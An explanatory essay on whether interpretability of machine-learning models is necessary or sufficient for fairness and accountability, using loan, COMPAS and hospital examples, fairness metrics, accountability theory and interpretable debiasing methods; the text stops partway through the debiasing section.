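# Interpretability and Accountability: Whether Understanding an AI Model Is Enough to Make It Fair and Answerable

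## What do "understanding a model" and "being accountable for it" mean?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs. Such a model is a program whose internal numbers a computer adjusts to fit past examples, unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that a person wrote. Banks use models to score loan applications, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and welfare offices use them to choose which claims to investigate. Accountability is a relation between people or organisations in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences.

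Many researchers and official guidelines treat interpretability as a condition of fair and responsible AI. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what these terms mean, and people use most of them loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable although the term had no agreed technical meaning. He suspected that it covered several different ideas.

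### One refused loan, four questions

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year. A model scored her application, the score fell below the bank's cut-off, and a letter went out. She might want to know any of these things:

- How did the model compute the refusal?
- Why do women, or people from her neighbourhood, get more refusals than other applicants?
- Was the refusal justified?
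- Who has to answer for it?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. An engineer could trace how the model calculated the score from the applicant's income, debts and late payments without knowing why the women in the bank's records have shorter credit histories than the men. Knowing why would not settle whether a bank should refuse people on those grounds. That requires a standard, such as lending law or the bank's own policy. Even if everyone agreed that the refusal was wrong, the bank might blame the software firm that sold it the model, and the firm might blame the credit bureau that supplied the data.

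Interpretability research mostly addresses how a model computes its output. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a hospital example where this is not enough. A model predicts which patients will need to come back, and it underestimates the risk for one racial group. An explanation may correctly identify the previous year's health-care costs as an important feature. But the group had low costs because its members could not afford adequate care, and examining the model cannot reveal this.

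### Ways of understanding a model

An intrinsically interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly. "Refuse if debts exceed half of yearly income; otherwise refuse after three late payments in a year; otherwise approve" is a complete model of this kind. Credit scoring has long favoured simple models. Lipton reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models by logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

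A simple form does not guarantee that people can understand a model, though. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A rule list with thousands of entries fails this test, while a compact neural network might do better. Reading a model's weights one at a time can also be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

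When a model is too large to read or its owner keeps it secret, people fall back on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. One common type is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. For the refused applicant, it might show that 25 of the 40 missing points came from debts and 15 from late payments.

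Suppose her debts alone would have lowered the score by 20 points and her late payments alone by 10, but the two together lower it by 40 because the model adds a further penalty for the combination. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, calculates each feature's share by averaging its effect over the orders in which the features could enter the calculation. Debts account for 20 points if they enter before the late payments and 30 if they enter after, so their share is 25. Late payments account for 10 or 20, so their share is 15. This split is reasonable, but it is a convention, and another convention would divide the joint effect differently. LIME, another popular method, instead fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on slightly altered copies of her application.

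The other common type of post-hoc explanation is the counterfactual, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In an example from an impact case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, a loan applicant earned £30,000, and the lender would have approved her at £45,000. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that producing such a statement doesn't require describing the algorithm's full logic. The explanation is therefore easy for the bank to provide and for the applicant to follow, but she learns very little about the model from it.

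One decision can have several true explanations. Smart and Kasirzadeh imagine a model that recommends against hiring a candidate. A ranking of features points to the candidate's education, a SHAP analysis points to work experience, interview performance and age, and a counterfactual shows that changing the candidate's gender would have reversed the recommendation. An employer who could choose which explanation to give could leave out the one that reveals the effect of gender. Post-hoc explanations also come with no general guarantee of faithfulness, meaning how closely they match what drives the model's output.

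Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers computed as the network processes a particular input). For example, researchers might find a pattern of activations that tracks whether an applicant is a woman, delete it, and check whether the refusal turns into an approval. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that such work must both examine the model's internals and intervene on them, so that the result supports a claim about cause and not only about correlation. Attribution methods, by contrast, identify which inputs matter without revealing the computation that connects them to the output.

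The difference matters because two models can give the same outputs on every test case even though one uses a sound rule and the other uses a shortcut that fails when conditions change. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss the others. They also note that the work is slow and expensive, and that it requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders often lack.

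### Transparency and understanding

That last obstacle concerns disclosure. Transparency, in the sense that matters for accountability, is what an organisation discloses, which is different from what a particular person understands. Writers often merge the two. Lipton uses "transparency" for a person's grasp of how a model works. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) counts three kinds of disclosure as part of interpretability: access (whether outsiders can query the model), openness (whether the developer has released the code and weights) and documentation (whether the developer has described the training).

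It seems better to keep them apart, since each occurs without the other. A bank could publish a model's million weights, and applicants would understand the model no better. A loan officer could know the three-line rule list above by heart while the bank treats it as a trade secret. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the point about the records of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. If an agent produces a million justifications that no human can read, its overseer cannot inspect its conduct, even if every justification is correct.

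Whether a model is interpretable depends on who needs to understand it and why. An engineer looking for a fault, a judge deciding a complaint and an applicant wondering whether to apply again need to understand different things, and an explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the others.

### When groups fare differently

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for treating people differently. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (Baumann and Rumberger, 2018) summarises Germany's General Act on Equal Treatment, which protects ethnic or national origin, gender, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. According to this summary, the act covers jobs as well as goods and services offered to the public.

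A bank cannot make its model neutral by deleting these columns from the data, because other columns may act as proxies. A proxy is a feature or target that stands in for something else, as postcode can for ethnicity. In the hospital example, the proxy was the target, with low cost standing in for low medical need. Baumann and Rumberger connect this with what economists call statistical discrimination. A decision-maker with no prejudice uses a trait that is easy to observe to guess at one that is hard to observe, as machine learning largely does, and the guess disadvantages people who differ from their group's average.

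A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a model's decisions or errors, whatever its cause. Bias is a disparity, or a reliance on a protected attribute, that someone judges unjustified. If the bank refuses more women than men because the women who apply have larger debts, there is a disparity, and people can argue about whether it is a bias. Bias can also exist without a visible disparity. A model might mark every woman down and still refuse men and women at equal rates because the women who applied had better records.

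Measuring a disparity starts with counts. Suppose the model flags applicants it predicts will default, the bank refuses everyone flagged, and an observer knows who would have repaid, which no real bank can know. Here are invented figures for two groups of 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would have defaulted (true positives, TP) | 15 | 30 |
| Flagged, would have repaid (false positives, FP) | 10 | 10 |
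| Not flagged, would have defaulted (false negatives, FN) | 5 | 10 |
| Not flagged, would have repaid (true negatives, TN) | 70 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

In the methodology of its investigation of a welfare model, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports sets out four measures that one can calculate from such a table. For the loans, they are as follows.

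| Measure | Formula | Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / total | What share of the group does the model flag? | 25% | 40% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Of those who would have repaid, what share does the model flag? | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | Of those flagged, what share would have repaid? | 40% | 25% |
| False positive share | FP / total | What share of the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 10% | 10% |

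Judged by flag rate, group B has the worse deal, and likewise by false positive rate: a creditworthy member of B runs a higher risk of refusal than a creditworthy member of A. Judged by false discovery rate, it is group A that has a complaint, because more of its refusals were mistakes. Judged by false positive share, the groups fare the same. All of this comes from one model and one set of decisions. The measures come apart because 40 members of B would have defaulted against 20 of A, and with unequal underlying rates a lender generally cannot equalise all four at once. "The model is fair" therefore means little until the speaker names the measure. (Researchers call equality of flag rates statistical or demographic parity, and equality of false positive rates predictive equality.)

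The formulas use no information about the inside of the model, so anyone with the counts and the group memberships can apply them to a rule list, a neural network or a human clerk. Checking a system this way is called outcome testing. Because it doesn't require understanding the model, it raises the question of how much fairness depends on interpretability.

### What it takes to be accountable

Most writers on algorithms borrow their account of accountability from public administration, where Bovens set it out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens was asking whether the European Union's institutions answered to anyone, and found that "accountability" had become a word for good government in general. He replaced this with a narrower definition that could be checked, in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament,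 an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

In the loan case, the actor is the bank and the forum might be a financial ombudsman. The account would cover what data the bank used, why it set the cut-off where it did, and what it knew about refusal rates for men and women. The ombudsman can ask for more detail, then rule for or against the bank. If the bank loses, it may have to reconsider the application or pay compensation.

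Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible, because without that possibility an actor is volunteering information rather than being held to account. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but are still good at getting redress. Kun (2025), who applies the scheme to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says more bluntly that there is no accountability without sanctions, and that understanding what an AI system did is not enough to offset the power its owners have over its users. Bovens also argues that transparency does not amount to accountability, because an organisation can publish everything without any particular forum having to examine it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that use language models, adds the standards against which the forum judges, which Bovens left mostly implicit.

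Interpretability helps with only one part of this, the account. An explanation of the model can help the bank explain its conduct and help the ombudsman ask better questions, but it does not create an ombudsman. Explaining is also not the same as justifying, since a bank could describe exactly how its model marked women down and have no defence for it.

The actor is the person or organisation responsible for the model, not the model itself. Some of Kun's phrasing treats the AI as the agent that a forum questions, but in his working definition the forum questions a responsible party. *No One to Blame* (2026) assigns the duty to explain and justify a system to people such as its developers and users. *Follow the Norm* (2026) adds that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, even though human-like design tempts users to treat them as such. Unlike a model, an organisation has obligations,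 and it has money and a reputation to lose. Bovens accepts organisations as actors, so the forum does not have to find out which of many employees did what.

### Answering and taking the blame

Being answerable for something is different from being to blame for it, though people often take "accountable" to mean punishment for wrongdoing. Baum and colleagues define answerability as being open to a demand for reasons, and blameworthiness as being a fitting target of blame or resentment. If asked for its reasons, the bank might offer a justification, saying that the refusal was right because the applicant's debts were so heavy that lending to her would have been irresponsible. Or it might offer an excuse, admitting that the refusal was wrong but explaining that the credit bureau had mixed up two people's files and the bank could not have known. If either reply holds, the bank has answered for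 the refusal and avoids blame; otherwise, it may be blamed.

The case is harder when the bank took every reasonable precaution and a creditworthy person still lost out. As Baum and colleagues present the philosopher David Shoemaker's view, there is then nothing to answer for, because answerability requires an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what one did. Baum and colleagues reply, following Kiener, that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. Answerability in their sense is strict, meaning that someone can be answerable without being at fault.

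The reply fits lending rather well, since a bank has that earlier opportunity when it chooses its data, cut-off and tests. But Baum and colleagues built their account for a single person who deploys an AI agent, and they say that extending it to institutions would take further work, so for a bank it is only a plausible analogy.

Baum and colleagues argue that people keep the right to demand an answer even when nobody can reconstruct which factors led to the system's decision. If that is correct, a bank with an opaque model owes the applicant an answer just as much as a bank with a rule list does, though its answer may be much worse. On their account, the bank's duty also doesn't excuse the software firm, because the user and the provider of a system can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

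### The two claims

One disputed claim is that interpretability is necessary for fair and accountable AI. Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025) make this claim about fairness in *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection*. They call interpretability and explainability "core requirements", even more so than for other uses of algorithms, because they say fairness is by nature a human concern. Lipton observes that accuracy scores offer little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race, so people who want fairness ask for models they can understand. An opaque system would count against the claim if people found and corrected its unfairness from outside, or if its makers gave a forum a proper account of it without anyone understanding how it works.

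The other claim is that interpretability is sufficient. Hardly anyone defends this explicitly, and Bovens and Kun reject similar claims. It is more often an unstated assumption. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanism makes it safer, and that researchers have largely left this untested. Inferring that a model is fair because we can explain it is the same type of step. Evidence against the claim would be a model that anyone could read but that still treated people unfairly, or one that was plainly unfair but for which nobody had to answer.

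Each claim has a part about fairness and a part about accountability, and one part can be true even if the other is false. A regulator may need only counts by group to detect a disparity, but group averages don't help the woman who was refused a loan dispute her own case.

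## Is interpretability needed to make AI fair?

Official guidance usually asks for explainable AI and fair AI together. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that covered explainability also covered fairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (Baker and Xiang, 2023) calls explainability "an essential foundation for every pillar" of responsible AI, including fairness, based on a review of studies in which explanations helped people check a model's fairness, safety or robustness. Those studies show that explanations can be useful, but proving them necessary would also require showing that people could not have made these checks another way.

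Some argue that AI must be interpretable to be fair because, without understanding a model, people seem unable to find its biases, fix them, or give the people affected reasons they can use.

### Finding a bias and repairing it

Someone who can see what a model relies on may notice a fault that doesn't show in its accuracy figures. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network, studied by Zech and colleagues, that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network was picking up the word "portable" on some images, which describes the X-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word helped predict disease, but the network could become much less accurate if a hospital bought new machines. Rudin argues that nobody could have missed this in an interpretable model, or even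 in a black box with an explanation attached. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. The example somewhat weakens the claim that interpretability is necessary, since Zech and colleagues noticed the problem in an ordinary neural network.

A lender that can read its model's weights could catch a proxy such as postcode in the same way. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, recommend simple models partly because readable weights make fairness problems easier to detect and mitigate. This does not show that interpretability is necessary, and some problems do not show up in the weights. As Deepak, Sanil and Jose note in *On Fairness and Interpretability*, one can judge interpretability one decision at a time, while judging fairness usually requires looking at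 many. A bank's refusal of one woman with large debts looks reasonable. Only a count across many applicants can show that the bank refuses women with such debts more often than men with the same debts.

Even after counting its errors, though, the bank may not know how to fix them. Suppose it learns that it refuses creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men. The cause might be a penalty for part-time work or a gap in the credit bureau's records, and each would need a different fix. Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid supports this point. The data included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records on cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The significant gains came when the team interpreted a model's results, found errors in the data and false assumptions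 about where it came from, and reprocessed the data.

That project was about accuracy, but its lesson seems to apply to fairness too, because faulty data also causes unfairness. Still, a bank can reduce a disparity without finding its cause. Where the law allows, it could set a lower cut-off for women's scores. More women would get loans, but the fault would remain in the records and could affect the next model that uses them.

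### The case for readable models

Rudin concludes that organisations should use intrinsically interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box on every input, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead.

Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age and past offences. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score based on more than 130 factors, which American courts use in bail and parole decisions. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short rule list, used Florida data to produce the following model, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years.

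- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that COMPAS and this rule list have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives in Broward County, Florida. Anyone can see that the rule list uses sex, and people can argue about whether it should. The comparison does not show that the rule list is fairer, because Rudin compares overall error rates, not error rates by race.

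In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that people could read directly, and it won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well on FICO's data as black boxes with explanations.

Rudin also suggests why this might happen often. A finite dataset usually allows many models that are about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This argument makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it, and finding the simple model can still take a lot of computation and expert time.

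Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Both versions permit a black box when no interpretable model can match it. So even Rudin's policy doesn't make interpretability a strict condition of fairness, though it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box.

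### Testing a sealed model from outside

COMPAS also shows how much people can learn about a model they cannot read. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the newsroom ProPublica compared COMPAS scores in Broward County with defendants' later records. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. The reporters needed only the scores, the later records and each defendant's race to find this gap in false positive rates.

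ProPublica then built a linear model of the scores, with race as one of the features, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even among people of similar age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this was a mistake. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model of its scores can give weight to race even if COMPAS does not. COMPAS may make no use of race beyond those correlations. The outside test therefore established the disparity but not its cause. A court needs to know the cause to decide whether two people with identical records would get different scores because of their race.

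Outside testing also reveals little about whether one defendant's score is right. Rudin notes that typing errors in the COMPAS questionnaire seem to be common. If staff get 1% of 130 entries wrong, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99^130) contain at least one mistake. Defendants can check for such mistakes only if they know what the court entered and which entries matter. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. Much of this ignorance comes from secrecy rather than complexity. Rudin says that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it.

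Testing is also limited by the need to know who belongs to which group. Datta and colleagues point out that American rules stop creditors from collecting demographic information in connection with a loan. A bank may therefore be unable to test its own model for the bias that the rules are meant to prevent.

Ayoobi and colleagues, who call interpretability a core requirement of fairness, designed a test that brings outcome testing closer to the individual. It compares a person with the people most similar to her. Suppose that the 100 applicants most like the refused woman include 40 women, of whom the model approved 50%, and 60 men, of whom it approved 80%. The 30-point gap is evidence of a local bias against women. The method then raises standard objections to this evidence:

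- Is the sample of similar people large enough?
- Does it contain enough members of both groups?
- Did anyone leave out people who belong in it?

Ayoobi and colleagues' method can combine several such samples into a structured debate, in which a person can see how strongly each argument counts for or against bias. The test is transparent and uses only the model's outputs, which is evidence that people can find bias and explain how they found it while the model stays opaque.

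Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. If other methods can achieve the same end, treating the lack of interpretability as the problem mistakes one possible solution for the problem and discourages people from looking for others. Krishnan also doubts that "interpretability" has a precise enough meaning to guide that search. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, draws on the philosophy of explanation to argue that the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. Taylor similarly recommends another approach, which is to judge the systems by their outcomes.

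### Trusting what nobody understands

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. Careful trials justified these treatments, whereas plausible explanations of how treatments work have often misled doctors. London concludes that in medicine, a model's accuracy in rigorous tests should matter more than whether anyone can explain it.

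In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this approach reliabilism and compares it with building interpretable models. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it may undermine two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. The pneumonia network illustrates the first. Testing it at other hospitals could reveal that it fails, but not that the word "portable" caused the failure.

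The comparison with medicine is less convincing for fairness. A trial can check whether a painkiller works because people broadly agree on what it should do, but they do not agree on which measure of fairness a lender should satisfy. A trial could confirm that a model has equal false positive rates for men and women, but neither a trial nor reading the model would settle whether these are the rates the bank ought to equalise. People are also owed different things in the two cases, because a patient mainly wants the drug to work, while a refused applicant may want to dispute the refusal.

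Human decision-makers are opaque too. Loan officers cannot inspect their own brains, and the reasons they give for a decision may not be the ones that led to it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argue that much of the demand for transparent algorithms rests on a double standard. In their view, people accept explanations from one another in terms of beliefs and aims, and should expect similar explanations of algorithmic decisions rather than a full account of how the algorithm works internally.

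In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in some situations. There are good reasons for this view. People have had a lifetime of practice in guessing where other people will go wrong, but none with neural networks. A single model can also repeat the same mistake in every branch of a bank, whereas a hundred loan officers would probably make different ones.

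One can also accept that humans and algorithms are alike and ask for more from both. Vredenburgh (2022) takes roughly this position in *The Right to Explanation*. Vredenburgh thinks that a bureaucracy can be as opaque as an algorithm and that people have a right to explanations from either, and would hold algorithms to at least as strict a standard as humans because techniques for explaining algorithms are already available and cheap.

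### Reasons that people can use

Vredenburgh bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers the abilities to have a say in the rules, adapt to them, and contest mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most when people cannot reasonably avoid an institution that has power over them. For example, teachers in Washington, D.C., lost their jobs because of a complex, proprietary performance score and could not find anyone to explain why.

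Someone might reply that audits are enough. Vredenburgh tests this reply on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, though he was qualified for them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory. Nobody ever explained the rejections to Behm, so evidence of unfairness might seem to be all he needed.

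However, most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because of her poor credit score. She probably doesn't know that the employer used the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, let alone that the proxy is doubtful. Until she knows the employer's reason, she has little basis for challenging the decision.

On this view, people need to know the rule, the reasons for it, and a general idea of what they could do to meet it, but not the model's weights. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian government system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when they had no income and rightly claimed benefits. A seasonal worker who is told this rule can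 see at once why a debt notice based on it is wrong.

The example is convenient because the rule really was that simple. Vredenburgh would let institutions keep complex models and explain them with simpler rules that are approximately true of them. Rudin's objection applies here, because if the simple rules agree with the model for 90% of people, they misinform the other 10%. Approximate rules may be good enough for criticising a policy, but they are much less useful to someone who suspects an error in her own case.

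Other philosophers reject a general right to an explanation. In *No Right to an Explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg argue that explanations sometimes serve a purpose. But they find such a right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated.

### When a simpler model is less fair

Using a simple model can also do harm. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that, under its assumptions, for any simple model there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and better for a disadvantaged group.

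They imagine an institution that ranks applicants and accepts them from the top. Each applicant has a true value, such as the chance of repaying a loan, which depends on their features but not on their group. The ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises with every step up in value. A model is simple if it sorts applicants into cells using only some of their features, then gives everyone in a cell the average value for that cell. Decision trees and models that drop variables are simple in this sense.

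Here are invented figures for a bank with 1,000 applicants from each group.

| Credit history | Income | Chance of repaying | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Steady | 90% | 400 | 200 |
| Clean | Unsteady | 60% | 200 | 200 |
| Patchy | Steady | 50% | 200 | 250 |
| Patchy | Unsteady | 20% | 200 | 350 |

The bank can make 600 loans. Suppose it uses a simple model based only on credit history. Of the 1,000 applicants with clean histories, on average 78% would repay. The model gives them all the same score, so the bank picks 600 at random. It can expect 468 of the 600 loans to be repaid, and 240 of the 600 to go to the disadvantaged group.

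Suppose the bank first lends to the 200 disadvantaged applicants who have both a clean history and a steady income, of whom 180 will repay. It gives the other 400 loans at random to the remaining 800 people with clean histories. Of these people, 75% repay and a quarter are disadvantaged, so this adds 300 repaid loans and 100 loans to the disadvantaged group. In total, 480 people repay and the disadvantaged group gets 300 loans, so the bank and the group both do better than under the simple model. That model could not distinguish the strongest disadvantaged applicants from weaker ones.

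Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that simplifying a model creates an incentive to discriminate. If the bank knows each applicant's credit history and income, knowing their group doesn't help it predict repayment. But when it knows only the credit history, group membership does help, because advantaged people with clean histories are more likely to have steady incomes too. These advantaged applicants repay 80% of the time, compared with 75% for disadvantaged people with clean histories. A bank that cares only about repayment would then give all 600 loans to the advantaged group.

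| What the bank uses | Loans repaid | Loans to the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 468 | 240 |
| Credit history and group | 480 | 0 |
| Credit history, income and group, with strong disadvantaged applicants first | 480 | 300 |
| Credit history and income | 540 | 200 |

Something like this may have happened in hiring. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on American rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly after the rules took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer ask about criminal records used race to guess who had one.

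The theorem does not show that complexity alone makes a model fairer. In the last row of the table, the most accurate rule gives fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than the simple one does. The improvement came from using group membership, which the law may forbid. With these figures and 600 loans, no rule that ignores group can beat the simple model on both counts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow the use of group membership partly to show what is lost by prohibiting it.

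The theorem has other limits. Its conclusion can fail even when the disadvantaged group has a lower average value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which that group also has more of the very best applicants, and there they find a simple model that nobody can improve on both counts. Their result does not cover linear models, so it excludes the logistic regressions common in credit scoring. It also takes the true values as given. A real bank may be predicting the wrong thing, as the hospital did when it treated low costs as low medical need, and a readable model might help someone notice.

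The theorem also does not imply that the loss is large, so it is compatible with Rudin's finding that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) similarly cautions that a formal trade-off between accuracy and fairness, or between accuracy and interpretability, does not directly imply a conflict between the underlying values.

### Necessary for what, and for whom?

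An AI system can be fair even if people cannot interpret it. Its error rates can be equal across groups whether or not anyone understands it, and outsiders can measure those rates. The claim that fairness requires interpretability holds only in narrower forms, about particular people and purposes.

To detect a disparity, a regulator needs outcomes, group membership and a chosen measure of fairness, but does not need to know how the model works. An engineer trying to remove the cause of the disparity usually needs to know what the model relies on, and often where the data came from. A court deciding whether a model uses race needs either to inspect the model or to run controlled tests that change only the race in an application. A refused applicant needs to know the rule, the reasons for it and the facts the bank used about her, in terms she can act on.

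None of them strictly needs a model simple enough to read, but one would help them all. So if a readable model is available that is just as accurate and treats the groups no worse, the bank should have to justify using anything else.

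## How do debiasing methods show what they change?

Researchers have proposed many ways for an organisation to reduce the bias it finds in its model. Most of these debiasing methods produce a model with a better fairness score, but often with somewhat lower accuracy. A bank, for example, can't tell from these two scores which applicants will now get a different answer, or what the new model relies on. Interpretable debiasing means trying to reduce bias with a method that shows people what it changes.

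### What ordinary debiasing hides

A bank can intervene at three stages. It can change the training data, for example by giving extra weight to women who repaid their loans. It can change the training itself, by adding a penalty for unfair results. Or it can keep the model and adjust its outputs, for example by setting separate cut-offs for men and women.

One common way to change the training is to add an adversary. A neural network first converts an application into a representation, which is a list of internal numbers, and then computes the score from that list. The adversary is a second network that predicts the applicant's sex from the same list. To erase sex from the representation, training adjusts the first network until the adversary fails. But the numbers are unlabeled, so nobody can tell what the network removed or what else it altered.

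Adversarial training may fail to erase the information it targets. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers until the adversary could recover demographic facts about the writers no better than chance. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the same representations, recovered those facts substantially more often.

Other methods use sex during training but produce a model that doesn't take it as an input. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that such a model can still treat men and women differently through proxies, and can discriminate within each group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of hair length. If a model gave points for long hair, women's average score would rise, but approval rates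 alone would not reveal that women with short hair gained nothing and men with long hair benefited.

In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) measured how much such choices matter to individuals. On each of five datasets, they trained an ordinary model, then debiased it with several standard methods tuned to reach similar accuracy and fairness. Of the people whose prediction changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed under all of them. This test is demanding because one unusual method is enough to shrink the overlap. But repeating a single method could also affect different people. On a dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year, one method that adds a fairness constraint to training changed 18.9% of predictions in an average run, but only 0.06% of predictions changed in all ten runs.

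The methods also differed in whom they made worse off to improve fairness. On the income data, two methods had similar fairness scores, but one put about 17% of each sex in the favourable class and the other only about 9%. The second reached equality largely by moving men out of that class, which critics call levelling down.

Krco and colleagues recommend asking how many people a debiasing step affects, in which direction, who they are, how the acceptance rate changes, and which subgroups still fare badly. A bank could answer these questions through outcome testing, by comparing the old model's decisions with the new one's. That comparison would not show what the new model relies on, which interpretable designs try to reveal.

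### Corrections that people can read

The simplest design changes the features themselves and keeps their names. He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019), in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, subtract from each feature the part that a straight-line relationship with the protected attribute predicts:

r = (I − P)x

Here x holds one feature's values for all applicants, measured from their average. P picks out the predictable part, I leaves x as it is, and r is the corrected feature. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and the men have credit histories of six years on average and the women four. The correction adds a year to every woman's history and takes a year from every man's, so both groups average five. A dial, λ, restores some of the original:

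r′ = r + λ(x − r)

The correction applies in full at λ = 0, shifts each applicant's history by six months at λ = 0.5, and disappears at λ = 1. Anyone can check this arithmetic. However, the correction guarantees only that no single corrected feature correlates with sex. A complex model might still recover sex from a combination of features.

Correction vectors let a neural network choose the adjustments, which can then differ from person to person. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Interpretable Learning via Correction Vectors*, write the design as:

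w = f(x), z = x + w

Now x is one person's list of features, f is the network, w is a list of corrections with one entry per feature, and z is the corrected list, which the adversary and the rest of the system take as input. The training can stay the same, except that the network's output must have as many entries as its input. A bank could then tell an applicant that the system had treated her credit history as eight months longer than it was.

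As an example, these are the average numbers of prior offences among criminal defendants in the COMPAS data before and after such a correction.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.41 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Corrected | 2.21 | 1.49 | 0.73 |

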